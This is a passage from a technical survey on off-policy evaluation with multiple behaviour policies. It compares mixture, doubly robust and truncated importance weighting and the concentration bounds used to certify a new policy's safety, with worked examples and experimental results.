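When every reward is 1, the error of mixture weighting comes entirely from the weights. The average weight should be 1, so if it is above 1 because the log happens to contain too many B's, the operator can see this and correct for it. Statisticians call a quantity with a known mean a control variate when it is used to correct an estimate in this way.

The correction also works when rewards differ between actions. Let $g(s,a)$ be a prediction of the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$. Instead of the weighted reward, each record contributes

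$$\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{avg}}(a\mid s)}\big(r-g(s,a)\big)+\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s)\,g(s,a'),$$

where $\pi_{\text{avg}}$ is the average behaviour policy. The weight now applies only to the part of the reward that the prediction missed. The last term adds back the predicted reward under the evaluation policy. This is the doubly robust form, so called because the estimate approaches the true value if either the action probabilities or the predictions are correct.

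When the operator knows the behaviour policies, even bad predictions cause no bias as long as they come from separate data, since the two terms with $g$ cancel on average. They do affect the variance, which is $0.37/n$ without predictions in the running example. Predicting 0.5 for both actions reduces the variance to $0.30/n$, while predicting 1 for A and 0 for B raises it to $0.45/n$.

Kallus and colleagues use this form to resolve the dilemma. They consider all unbiased estimators that combine any predictions with weights that may also depend on which policy produced the record. This class includes own-policy, inverse-variance and mixture weighting. The lowest possible variance in the class is $V^*/n$, where

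$$V^*=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{avg}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{avg}}(a\mid s)}\right)^{\!2}\sigma_r^2(s,a)\right]+\operatorname{Var}\big[v(s)\big].$$

Here $\sigma_r^2(s,a)$ is the variance of the reward for action $a$ in situation $s$, and $v(s)$ is the evaluation policy's expected reward in situation $s$. The formula includes variance from noise in the rewards and from differences between situations, but not from the behaviour policies' random choice of actions. In the running example, the minimum is $0.29/n$.

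Mixture weights reach this minimum when the prediction is the true expected reward $q(s,a)$. The best weights ignore which policy produced each record because only noise remains once the expected reward is subtracted, and for a given situation and action that noise has the same distribution whichever policy chose the action. Weighting some records with the same situation and action more than others would only add variance. With the same perfect predictions, the running example has a variance of $0.80/n$ under own-policy weighting and $0.42/n$ under inverse-variance weighting.

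The operator doesn't know $q$, so they have to fit a model of the rewards. Kallus and colleagues use cross-fitting, in which they divide each policy's records into parts, predict the rewards in each part with a model fitted without that part, and average the results. This keeps the estimate unbiased because no record is used to fit the model that predicts its reward. If the model approaches $q$ as the data grow, the estimator's variance approaches $V^*/n$, and they prove that essentially no well-behaved estimator can do better in large samples. In small samples the model may be poor, and the proof does not rule out that a simpler method has a smaller error.

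### A correction without a reward model

Huh and Seo (2026), in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*, obtain much of this gain without fitting a reward model. They use the fact that the ratio $\pi_k(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{avg}}(a\mid s)$ has a mean of exactly 1 over the pooled log, for every behaviour policy. Each policy therefore provides a control variate, and the estimator is

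$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{\text{records}}\left[\frac{\pi_e(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{avg}}(a\mid s)}\,r+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\left(1-\frac{\pi_k(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{avg}}(a\mid s)}\right)\right].$$

The best coefficients $\alpha$ solve $K$ linear equations in $K$ unknowns, $T\alpha=c$, where

$$T_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi_i\,\pi_j}{\pi_{\text{avg}}}\Big],\qquad c_i=\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\sum_a\frac{\pi_i\,\pi_e\,q}{\pi_{\text{avg}}}\Big],$$

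with the policies and $q$ all taken at the same situation $s$ and action $a$.

The entry $T_{ij}$ measures how much policies $i$ and $j$ overlap, and $c_i$ is the mean of the mixture-weighted reward in policy $i$'s batch. The operator can estimate both by averaging over that batch, without knowing $q$. In the running example, the equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.64&0.36\\0.36&1.64\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1\\\alpha_2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.256\\1.024\end{pmatrix},$$

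with the solution $\alpha_1=0.02$ and $\alpha_2=0.62$. A record of action A then contributes 0.88 if it succeeded and 0.48 if it failed. For action B the numbers are 1.12 and −0.48. The contributions average 0.64 for A and 0.64 for B, so it no longer matters how many of each the log contains. The variance is $0.29/n$, the lowest possible.

Huh and Seo derive this estimator by minimising the variance over a large class of unbiased estimators. Each estimator in the class divides every reward among the behaviour policies in shares that add up to the whole reward. The shares can be negative and can depend on the reward itself. Kondapaneni, Vévoda and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Multiple Importance Sampling*, had already found in computer graphics that negative weights can reduce the variance by more than Veach and Guibas' bounds allowed, since those bounds assumed non-negative weights.

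The equations also have a geometric reading. Treat $q(s,a)\,\pi_e(a\mid s)$, the evaluation policy multiplied by the expected rewards, as a point in a space with one coordinate for each combination of situation and action. The weighted sums of the behaviour policies form a flat subspace with at most $K$ dimensions. Solving $T\alpha=c$ finds the point in that subspace closest to $q\,\pi_e$, with squared distances divided by $\pi_{\text{avg}}$ and averaged over situations. If $D^2$ is the squared distance that remains, the estimator's variance exceeds the minimum by

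$$\frac1n\Big(D^2-\operatorname{Var}\big[v(s)\big]\Big).$$

The running example has two coordinates, 0.08 for A and 0.56 for B, and two different policies can reach any such point. A realistic problem has far more combinations of situations and actions than behaviour policies, so some excess variance usually remains.

The experiments used four classification data sets, converted into contextual bandits in which an action is a guess at the label and a correct guess earns 1. The evaluation policy always takes the guess of a trained classifier. The two behaviour policies follow this classifier 95% and 5% of the time, and otherwise guess at random. The table gives the standard deviation of the estimates over 200 trials on two of the data sets, when the behaviour policies are known. "1:10" means that the 95% policy supplied one record for every ten from the 5% policy.

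| Estimator | Digits, 1:10 | Digits, 10:1 | Letters, 1:10 | Letters, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-policy weighting | 0.037 | 0.012 | 0.021 | 0.0080 |
| Mixture weighting | 0.025 | 0.0053 | 0.014 | 0.0040 |
| Inverse-variance weighting | 0.015 | 0.0051 | 0.012 | 0.0041 |
| Mixture weighting with a reward model | 0.020 | 0.0036 | 0.012 | 0.0036 |
| Huh and Seo | 0.0072 | 0.0036 | 0.0092 | 0.0036 |

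Across all settings, including those with more behaviour policies and other degrees of randomness, the new estimator had a smaller error than own-policy, mixture and inverse-variance weighting in all 276 comparisons. When the behaviour policies had to be estimated, it had a smaller error in 262 of 276. In some settings it also beat the theoretically optimal method that uses a reward model, because that method is optimal only if the model's predictions are accurate, and the fitted model was imperfect.

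The experimental design probably favours the new estimator. Both behaviour policies are mixtures of the classifier and random guessing, so a weighted sum of them equals the evaluation policy exactly. If the classifier is usually right, $q\,\pi_e$ is almost the same as $\pi_e$ and lies close to the subspace. If the behaviour policies differ from the evaluation policy in more complicated ways, $q\,\pi_e$ may lie farther from the subspace.

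Huh and Seo also combine their correction with a reward model by applying the correction to the model's prediction errors. The resulting estimator had a smaller error than the method of Kallus and colleagues in all 92 settings with known behaviour policies, and in 66 of 92 with estimated ones. The optimality results for both estimators hold only in the limit of large samples, and Huh and Seo leave sequences of decisions to future work. The correction can also make contributions negative, as with the −0.48 above, which is a problem for bounds that require non-negative data.

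### Mixtures of whole trajectories

For trajectories, the mixture has to average the probabilities of whole runs. The environment's dynamics cancel as before, which leaves

$$w_{\text{mix}}(h)=\frac{\prod_{t}\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\prod_{t}\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

*Policy Gradient with Active Importance Sampling* (Papini, Manganini and colleagues, 2024) uses this form and points out that it is an ordinary importance weight whose denominator comes from a single mixture distribution. Computing the weight requires the probability of every recorded action under every behaviour policy, not only the one that took it.

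Averaging the policies' action probabilities at each step and then multiplying the averages gives a biased estimate. Suppose a trajectory makes the running example's choice twice. The average policy takes A half the time, so multiplying gives A, A a probability of 0.25. Its real probability in the pooled log is $(0.81+0.01)/2=0.41$, because one policy runs for the whole trajectory. After a first A, that policy is policy 1 with probability 0.9, which makes another A more likely.

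If every trajectory has a return of 1, averaging step by step gives an estimate with a mean of 1.23 instead of 1. With twenty repetitions, the mean is about 1,271. This error is dangerous for a safety constraint because it makes the new policy look better than it is.

Mixing at the level of single steps can still be useful in training, where the aim is to improve a policy rather than bound its value. *Reusing Past Samples in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Montenegro, Venturelli and colleagues, 2026) studies a popular training method that improves a policy through a series of small changes. The weight there corrects the choice of one action in a recorded situation, and the paper does not claim that the method estimates the policy's value without bias. Its guarantees on improvement include penalties that do not shrink as the method reuses data from more past policies, so it recommends keeping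 those policies close to one another.

With the correct mixture, long trajectories get much smaller weights than with own-policy weighting. If policy 1 takes B twenty times in a row, the own-policy weight is $8^{20}$, or about $10^{18}$. The mixture weight of the same trajectory is 0.19, because policy 2 produces it often. The largest mixture weight is about 315, for trajectories with ten A's and ten B's, which are unlikely under both behaviour policies. The mean squared weight is about 15 with mixture weighting, compared with about $8\times10^{15}$ with own-policy weighting. The mixture value is still 11 times larger than for a single step, so mixture weighting reduces the problem of long trajectories but does not solve it.

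Including a small pilot of the evaluation policy in the data limits the weights. If $n_e$ of the $n$ trajectories come from the evaluation policy, then $P_{\text{avg}}(h)$ is at least $(n_e/n)P_e(h)$, so no weight can exceed $n/n_e$. If the pilot supplies 10% of the trajectories, for example, every weight is at most 10, however long the trajectories are.

### Other weights for trajectories

Lai, Zou and Song (2020), in *Optimal Mixture Weights for Off-Policy Evaluation with Multiple Behavior Policies*, extend inverse-variance weighting to trajectories. Their "mixture weights" are the shares $\lambda_k$ given to the separate estimates, not weights for averaging the policies' probabilities.

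They also let the shares change from one time step to the next. The reward at step $t$ depends only on actions up to that step, so its importance weight needs only the factors for those actions. A behaviour policy may therefore give precise estimates of early rewards and very poor estimates of late ones. In the running example, weighting each step's reward by its own inverse variance gives policy 1 a share of 6% at the first step and about 1% at the second. The best shares also account for correlations between errors at different steps, and in theory the resulting estimate never has higher variance than one that uses a single share for the whole trajectory. A third version gives separate coefficients to the control variates of a doubly robust estimator.

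All these methods use half the data to estimate variances and the other half to estimate the value. In simulations of a recommender system with a single behaviour policy, this split made them worse than the standard estimators, because combining batches had no benefit. With five behaviour policies, constant shares worked best for plain importance weighting, although time-dependent shares are better in theory. Time-dependent shares worked best for doubly robust estimators, while separate coefficients for the control variates helped little. The more flexible methods must estimate and invert large covariance matrices, which amplifies errors. Lai and colleagues did not compare their methods with mixture weighting.

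Montenegro, Mansutti and colleagues (2026), in *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, limit the weights in another way. They study training, where each policy depends on earlier data and this dependence can bias mixture weighting. They instead give each batch a constant share and replace the own-policy weight $w$ with

$$\frac{1}{(1-\lambda)\frac1w+\lambda},\qquad 0<\lambda\le1.$$

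This power-mean correction is a weighted harmonic mean of $w$ and 1, and it never exceeds $1/\lambda$. It uses only the probabilities under the evaluation policy and the policy that produced the trajectory, so the operator need not store all the old policies. With a suitable $\lambda$ and a limit on how far the policies differ, the error in estimating the direction of improvement provably shrinks as the inverse square root of the total number of reused trajectories, up to logarithmic factors.

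The correction introduces a bias that shrinks along with $\lambda$ as data accumulate. In the running example with $\lambda=0.1$, the weight of 8 falls to 4.7 and the estimate averages 0.53 instead of 0.64. The bias can also be upward, because the correction raises weights below 1. If only action A earned a reward, policy 1's batch would overestimate the value by about 8%. A lower bound that uses these weights must therefore account for the bias explicitly.

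## How are weighted returns turned into a lower bound?

The 95% bounds so far subtract 1.645 standard errors from the average weighted return. This assumes the average is normally distributed, which can make the bound badly wrong in a safety test. Suppose an operator scores 100 runs of the evaluation policy itself, giving 1 to a harmless run and 0 to a harmful one, and harm occurs in 1% of runs. No harm appears in 37% of such logs. Every score is then 1, the standard error is 0, and the supposed 95% bound is 1, above the true value of 0.99.

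Concentration inequalities avoid this problem because they hold for every distribution whose values lie within known limits. Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the weighted returns, $\bar X$ their average and $V$ the evaluation policy's value. The $X_i$ are independent because each trajectory is a separate run. If returns are rescaled to between 0 and 1, each $X_i$ lies between 0 and the largest possible weight $b_i$, which can differ between behaviour policies.

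### Bounds from the range, the variance and the whole distribution

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the average and the ranges. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$V\;\ge\;\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)\sum_i b_i^2}{2n^2}}.$$

If every term has the same range $b$, the amount subtracted is $b\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$. This equals $(b/2)\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/n}$, and $b/2$ is the largest standard deviation that a quantity between 0 and $b$ can have. The amount subtracted under Hoeffding's inequality is therefore always as large as if half the terms were 0 and half were $b$. Usually, though, most weighted returns are small and very few are near $b$.

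The empirical Bernstein bound of Maurer and Pontil replaces the worst case with the sample variance $S^2$:

$$V\;\ge\;\bar X-\sqrt{\frac{2S^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The formula now divides the range by roughly $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$, so the range's effect shrinks much faster as data accumulate. However, all terms must share one range, which Thomas warns can make the bound loose when the data come from several behaviour policies. For example, suppose one term out of 100 can reach 100 and the others only 0.1. At $\delta=0.05$, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 1.2, while the range term of the empirical Bernstein bound alone subtracts 8.7.

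Anderson's bound uses the whole distribution of the observed values. It relies on a theorem about $F(x)$, the probability that a weighted return is at most $x$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of observed values that are at most $x$ differs from $F(x)$ by no more than

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

for all $x$ at once. The bound is the smallest mean that any distribution within this band could have. With the observed values sorted as $z_1\le\dots\le z_n$ and $z_0=0$, it is

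$$V\;\ge\;\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(z_{i+1}-z_i)\,\max\Big\{0,\;1-\frac in-\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

To compute the bound, the user replaces the largest share $\varepsilon$ of the sample values with 0 and takes the average. The formula does not include the largest possible weight, which is a great advantage when that weight is extremely large. But the method zeroes the top values even when they are not extreme, so the bound tends to be loose for distributions without a long upper tail.

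The theorem behind Anderson's bound assumes that the values are independent draws from the same distribution, but weighted returns from different behaviour policies have different distributions. In the running example, both batches have mean 0.64, but a weighted return from policy 1 can be 8, while one from policy 2 can be at most 2. Thomas and colleagues found no obvious way to extend the bound to this case. An operator can still apply it to one policy's batch. For policy 2's 500 records, this gives a lower bound of 0.54 when the observed frequencies match their expected values.

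Thomas also considers a bound that divides the records into groups and takes the median of the group averages. This bound requires the terms to be identically distributed and their variance to be known, and a bound on that variance computed from data again depends on the range of the terms.

### Truncating, rescaling and solving for the value

Thomas and colleagues give a bound that works for several behaviour policies, as the empirical Bernstein bound does, but does not depend on the largest possible weight. Their theorem does this in four steps.

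1. Choose a limit $c_i>0$ for each term and replace every weighted return above its limit by that limit: $Y_i=\min\{X_i,c_i\}$.
2. Divide by the limit: $Z_i=Y_i/c_i$. Every $Z_i$ now lies between 0 and 1, whichever policy produced the record.
3. Apply the empirical Bernstein bound to the $Z_i$. Let $\bar Z$ be their average and $S_Z^2$ their sample variance. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

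$$\mathbb E[\bar Z]\;\ge\;\bar Z-\sqrt{\frac{2S_Z^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

4. Solve for the value. Because $\mathbb E[Y_i]\le\mathbb E[X_i]\le V$ for every record,

$$\mathbb E[\bar Z]=\frac1n\sum_i\frac{\mathbb E[Y_i]}{c_i}\;\le\;\frac Vn\sum_i\frac1{c_i}.$$

Combining the last two lines gives the bound:

$$V\;\ge\;\frac{n}{\sum_i 1/c_i}\left[\bar Z-\sqrt{\frac{2S_Z^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}\right].$$

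Each term has a mean of at most $V$, so any weighted average of the terms does too. We can therefore still get a lower bound on $V$ after rescaling the terms by different amounts, although such rescaling would normally make it impossible to recover a bound on their average.

The limits also determine how much each batch counts, since a record's weight in the final estimate is proportional to $1/c_i$. In the running example, own-policy weighting gives returns of at most 8 from policy 1 and 2 from policy 2. If the operator uses these as the limits, nothing is truncated, and policy 1's batch gets a 20% share and policy 2's gets 80%. This weighting reduces the influence of the noisier batch, much as inverse-variance weighting does, but requires no variance estimates.

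The two inequalities in step 4 can make the bound lower than necessary, but they can't make it invalid. Truncation can only lower a weighted return, so $\mathbb E[Y_i]\le\mathbb E[X_i]$. Incomplete coverage can only lower the mean, so $\mathbb E[X_i]\le V$. Both arguments require nonnegative returns. If returns could be negative, a large weight could produce a large negative term. Truncating from above would not shorten that lower tail, and truncating from below would raise the mean.

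### Choosing the limit

A high limit leaves the range term large, while a low limit removes too much of the mean. The best value depends on the data, but the theorem requires fixed limits. If the operator tries many limits on the same records and reports the largest bound, the error rate can exceed $\delta$, for the same reason it can when the operator chooses the best of many candidate policies.

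Thomas and colleagues therefore use one twentieth of each policy's records to choose a single limit $c$ for all terms, and compute the bound from the rest. They choose the $c$ that maximises

$$\bar Y_{\text{pre}}-\sqrt{\frac{2S_{\text{pre}}^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n_{\text{post}}}}-\frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n_{\text{post}}-1)},$$

where "pre" refers to the small part and "post" to the rest. This predicts the bound from the truncated average and variance in the small part. They consider only limits of at least 1, since the value itself lies between 0 and 1. Giving up 5% of the data costs little, because it increases the standard error by only about 2.6%. A poor choice of $c$ makes the bound looser but still leaves it valid. Thomas and colleagues call the selection method ad hoc and suggest that a better one would also adapt how much data to set aside. If the limits come from the known action probabilities,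 as with 8 and 2 above, no separate data is necessary.

Thomas describes an earlier method by Bottou and colleagues that doesn't use separate data to choose the limit. It takes the fifth-largest weight in the log as the limit, sets larger weights to 0, and applies the empirical Bernstein bound to the same records. The guarantee is only approximate because the limit depends on the data whose range it is supposed to fix. Setting large weights to 0 also lowers the mean more than reducing them to the limit would.

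### Mountain car and advertising

The main comparison in Thomas and colleagues uses a simplified version of mountain car, a simulation in which a car has to climb out of a valley. Each trajectory has 20 steps. The behaviour policy is mediocre, and the evaluation policy is the same policy changed in a direction that should improve performance. The largest possible weighted return is more than a billion, because the most extreme ratio of action probabilities could occur at every step. Among 100,000 trajectories, the largest observed weighted return was about 316 and the average was 0.191.

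| Method | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncation theorem | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds are valid but uninformative, since they are negative and the value is known to be at least 0. Anderson's bound is positive but far below the average. For 100,000 records, $\varepsilon$ is 0.0043, so the method in effect replaces the largest 430 or so weighted returns with 0. This lowers the average from 0.191 to 0.055, so those trajectories supplied more than two thirds of it. The truncation theorem keeps much of their contribution. The best limit was around 100, which affects only the most extreme returns and makes the range term less than 0.01.

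The second experiment simulated a website that chooses between two classes of advertisement. Adobe built the simulator from a large company's visitor data, with 31 numbers describing each visitor. A trajectory is 20 choices, and its return is the number of clicks. The true value was about 0.0765 clicks for the behaviour policy and 0.086 for the evaluation policy. Clicks are close to random, and so rare that most trajectories contain none.

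With 2 million trajectories from the behaviour policy, the 95% lower bound for the evaluation policy was 0.077, just above the behaviour policy's value. Thomas and colleagues note that such a small guaranteed gain might not justify the cost of switching. They collected 3 million more trajectories, which raised the bound to 0.0803. Hoeffding's inequality gave no bound above −22 at any sample size they tried. Several million trajectories is a realistic amount of data for the real website, which had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day.

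They then deployed the evaluation policy in the simulator, collected another million trajectories, and computed a bound from all 6 million. The paper prints this bound as 0.81, which is probably a misprint for 0.081, since 0.81 is more than nine times the true value. This is the only bound in either experiment that combines data from two policies, so although the theorem's proof covers several behaviour policies, the experiments provide little evidence of how tight the bound is in that case.

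### Mixture weighting requires a common limit

With mixture weighting, the terms have the right mean only when averaged over both batches. In the running example, they average 0.256 for policy 1 and 1.024 for policy 2, instead of 0.64. The condition $\mathbb E[X_i]\le V$ therefore fails for every record from policy 2, so the theorem does not apply as stated.

It can be repaired by giving all terms the same limit $c$. Every record then has the same influence, and step 4 needs only the overall average:

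$$\mathbb E[\bar Z]=\frac1{nc}\sum_i\mathbb E[Y_i]\;\le\;\frac1{nc}\sum_i\mathbb E[X_i]\;\le\;\frac Vc.$$

Policy-specific limits can produce a false bound even when they truncate nothing. The mixture weights are at most 1.6, so limits of 3.2 for policy 1 and 1.6 for policy 2 truncate nothing. But these limits give the batches shares of one third and two thirds, so the estimate averages $0.256/3+2\times1.024/3\approx0.77$. With 1,000 records, subtracting the usual terms leaves a "95% lower bound" of about 0.67, although the true value is 0.64. More data would move the bound further from the true value, towards 0.77.

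For the same reason, the records used to compute the bound must come from the policies in the same proportions used to compute the mixture weights. Setting aside one twentieth of each batch preserves these proportions. An operator who instead sets aside a random twentieth of the pooled log may change them and then have to recompute the weights.

The next table shows 95% bounds for the running example, assuming the log's averages and variances equal their expected values. For own-policy weighting, Hoeffding's inequality uses the separate ranges of 8 and 2, while the empirical Bernstein bound has to use 8 for every record.

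| Bound | Own-policy weighting | Mixture weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Truncation theorem, limits 8 and 2 | 0.54 | not valid |

Only mixture weighting passes the threshold of 0.55. Own-policy weighting falls just short even after rescaling by the separate limits. Discarding policy 1's records and applying the empirical Bernstein bound to policy 2's also falls just short, at 0.545.

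The empirical Bernstein bound is quadratic in $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)}$, so the operator can set it equal to the threshold of 0.55 and solve for $\delta$. The confidence that the policy reaches the threshold is 98.6% with mixture weighting and 34% with own-policy weighting.

Under mixture weighting, Hoeffding's inequality gives a higher lower bound than the empirical Bernstein bound. The weighted rewards lie between 0 and 1.6, so Hoeffding's inequality in effect uses a standard deviation of 0.8, the largest possible for that range. The empirical Bernstein bound uses the actual standard deviation of the pooled records, but this is only slightly smaller, at 0.72, and the bound also subtracts a range term. The 0.72 includes the difference between the two batch means, which does not contribute to the estimate's error when the batch sizes are fixed. With long trajectories, the empirical Bernstein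 bound does better because the largest possible weight is far greater than the typical one. The operator has to choose a bound before seeing the data, or compute both with $\delta/2$ and use the larger.

The averages in a real log will differ from their expected values. With mixture weighting and Hoeffding's inequality, the policy is approved if the estimate reaches about 0.612, which happens in roughly 93% of logs. Under the normal approximation, it was approved in more than 99%. Replacing the approximate guarantee with an exact one therefore lowers the approval rate for this safe policy by only a few percentage points.

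### A truncated mixture estimator

Papini, Metelli and colleagues (2019), in *Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, combine mixture weighting and truncation in a different way. They truncate the weight rather than the weighted return, and they calculate the limit from a measure of how much the policies differ:

$$\hat V_M=\frac1n\sum_i\min\{M,\,w_{\text{mix}}(H_i)\}\,G(H_i),\qquad M=\sqrt{\frac{n\,d_2}{\ln(1/\delta)}}.$$

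Here $d_2$ is the mean squared mixture weight over the pooled log, or 1 plus the variance of the weight. It is a form of the Rényi divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. It equals 1 if the evaluation policy matches the mixture of behaviour policies and grows as they move apart. For returns between 0 and 1, the lower bound is

$$V\;\ge\;\hat V_M-\Big(\sqrt2+\tfrac13\Big)\sqrt{\frac{d_2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

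The $\sqrt2$ comes from the variance of the truncated estimate, which is at most $d_2/n$. The $\tfrac13$ comes from the range term, which shrinks at the same rate as the variance term because of the limit $M$. Truncation also lowers the estimate by at most $d_2/M$ on average. A lower bound is still valid without a correction for this bias, but an upper bound needs one, so its constant is $\sqrt2+\tfrac43$.

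In the running example, $d_2=0.5\times0.4^2+0.5\times1.6^2=1.36$. The truncation limit is about 21, so it truncates nothing, and the bound is 0.53. This is worse than the bound from Hoeffding's inequality because the range was already small. If a trajectory instead repeats the choice twenty times, the largest mixture weight is about 315 and $d_2$ is about 15. With 1,000 trajectories, Hoeffding's inequality would subtract about 12, while the divergence-based bound truncates weights at about 70 and subtracts 0.37. For a policy with value 0.64, the divergence-based bound would be about 0.27 or slightly less.

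If the mean squared weight is infinite, a version of the bound that uses a lower power of the weight still works, but it tightens more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. *Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization* (Metelli, Papini and colleagues, 2020) takes the uncertainty from importance weighting into account in algorithms that train a policy by updating it several times on the same batch.

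$d_2$ is usually hard to know. In the example it follows from the action probabilities because there is only one situation, but in general it also depends on how often each situation arises, and therefore on the environment's unknown dynamics. Papini and colleagues call the divergence between trajectory distributions intractable, and estimating it from samples would lose the guarantee. In their experiments, they avoid the problem by drawing the parameters of a deterministic policy from a normal distribution before each run, because the divergence between two normal distributions has a simple formula. For a mixture, they use an upper limit on $d_2$, the harmonic mean of the divergences from the separate components. In the running example these divergences are 6.44 and 1.11, and their harmonic mean is 1.90, which is a valid limit but well above the true value of 1.36.

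A small pilot of the evaluation policy also solves the problem. If the pilot supplies 10% of the trajectories, every mixture weight is at most 10. Since the weights average at most 1, their mean square is also at most 10 in any environment, so the operator can use 10 in place of $d_2$. With 1,000 trajectories, the bound is then 0.30 below the estimate, compared with 0.39 for Hoeffding's inequality.

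Azize and Gaizi (2021), in *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*, use this kind of lower bound as a check during learning. Their algorithm adds up the lower bounds for the policies run so far and the next candidate, and runs the candidate only if the sum stays above a set fraction of the total return a baseline policy would have produced. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, the algorithm stayed close to the baseline with this check but did worse than the baseline without it.

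### Approximate bounds: the t-test and the bootstrap

Student's t-test gives a much tighter bound by assuming that the average is normally distributed:

$$\bar X-t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}\frac{S}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,n-1}$ comes from the t distribution and is close to 1.645 for $\delta=0.05$ and a large sample. The range does not appear at all. In the running example the bounds are 0.56 for own-policy weighting and 0.60 for mixture weighting, so the t-test would approve the policy under either.

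The bootstrap estimates the distribution of the average from the data. The user draws $n$ records from the log with replacement, computes their average, and repeats this, typically 2,000 times. The simplest 95% lower bound is the value that 5% of these averages fall below. The version that Thomas and colleagues use, called BCa, shifts this cut-off to correct for bias and skewness. With mixture weighting and fixed batch sizes, the resampling should take place within each policy's batch, so that the repetitions differ in the same way as the real logs would. (The resampled data can also come from a fitted model of the environment, which is a different method with its own sources of error.)

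Thomas and colleagues measured how often such bounds exceed the true mean, using 100,000 trials with samples of between 20 and 2,000 values from a gamma distribution, which has a longer upper tail than lower tail. At $\delta=0.05$, the bound from the truncation theorem never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's error rate started well below 5% and rose towards it as the samples grew. BCa's error rate stayed around 5% at all sample sizes. In a similar experiment in Thomas's thesis, with a million trials, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5%.

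The t-test gives a conservative lower bound here because the distribution has a long upper tail. When the sample average is too high, it is usually because of some unusually large values, which also increase the standard deviation, so the bound rises less than the average does. Weighted returns usually have the same shape, so their lower bounds also tend to be conservative, but upper bounds computed this way would fail too often.

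The gamma distribution is a mild test, however. The largest of 100,000 draws from it would typically be about seven times the mean, while the largest weighted return in the mountain-car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. Results on simulated policies are more relevant. Besides the error rate below 0.6% in mountain car, Thomas and colleagues report that none of the three methods approved an unsafe policy in a small grid world or an advertising problem. These figures count unsafe policies that passed, so they also depend on how many unsafe policies the algorithms proposed, and they do not show how often the bounds were too high.

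Approximate bounds also need less data. In mountain car, the bootstrap allowed a first improvement with as few as 50 trajectories. A separate test searched for a new policy once on a fixed data set. In that test, using the truncation theorem never led to an approved change with 50 trajectories, but it did with 900.

Thomas gives two reasons for accepting approximate bounds. Medical researchers commonly use BCa, and assuming that the average is normal may be less of a problem than assuming that the environment stays the same. The second reason is sensible for large samples from a changing environment, but it does not apply to rare harms. In the example of 100 harmless runs, the t-test and the bootstrap both give a bound of 1 because every return is 1, while Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid bound of 0.88.

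The bootstrap also works for estimators that are not simple averages. One common choice divides the sum of the weighted returns by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This usually reduces the variance a lot, but it biases the estimate towards the value of the behaviour policies. With a single record, the weight cancels and the estimate is that record's return. If the evaluation policy is worse than the behaviour policies, the bias is upward. Thomas therefore recommends using the bootstrap with this estimator only if the user can accept a result that may actually be a lower bound on the best behaviour policy's value.

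### Why the smallest variance need not give the highest bound

For the t-test, reducing the variance always tightens the bound. The exact bounds also depend on the most extreme values a term could take, and reducing the variance can leave those values unchanged or make them harder to control.

With mixture weights and perfect predictions, for instance, the doubly robust form reduces the variance in the running example from $0.37/n$ to $0.29/n$. But the contributions range from −0.48 to 1.12, so they still span 1.6 and Hoeffding's bound stays at 0.58. The empirical Bernstein bound improves from 0.56 to 0.58, so even perfect predictions give almost no improvement over Hoeffding's inequality without them.

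Negative contributions matter more for long trajectories. When an outcome is worse than predicted, a large weight multiplies a negative number. For example, with own-policy weighting and a predicted reward of 0.7, a failed action B from policy 1 contributes $8\times(0-0.7)+0.64=-4.96$. If weights can reach a billion, negative contributions can reach a similar magnitude, and truncating from above doesn't limit them. The user then has to put the full range into the formula and may get a bound like the −129,703 in the mountain-car table, however small the actual variance is.

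Thomas faced the same problem with per-decision importance sampling, which weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that point. It usually has much lower variance than weighting whole returns, but it can produce large negative values when rewards are negative. He therefore rescaled each reward to be non-negative before weighting it. The mean squared error was then typically 1.5 to 15 times lower than with weighted whole returns, a smaller gain than the unmodified per-decision estimator often achieved. He still preferred the rescaled version for lower bounds because it works with truncation.

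Truncating the weights in a doubly robust estimator can be safe in one case. For one-step problems, replacing $w$ with $\min\{w,c\}$ changes the mean by

$$-\,\mathbb E\big[(w-\min\{w,c\})\,(q(s,a)-g(s,a))\big],$$

where $q$ is the true expected reward and $g$ the prediction. If the predictions never exceed the true expected rewards, this change cannot be positive, and truncation again errs only downward. Predicting 0 everywhere satisfies the condition and gives back the ordinary weighted return. A more accurate prediction reduces the variance further, but the operator would have to show that it is nowhere too high, using the same kind of limited data that made a lower bound necessary.

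## Can large weights be tamed with less loss?

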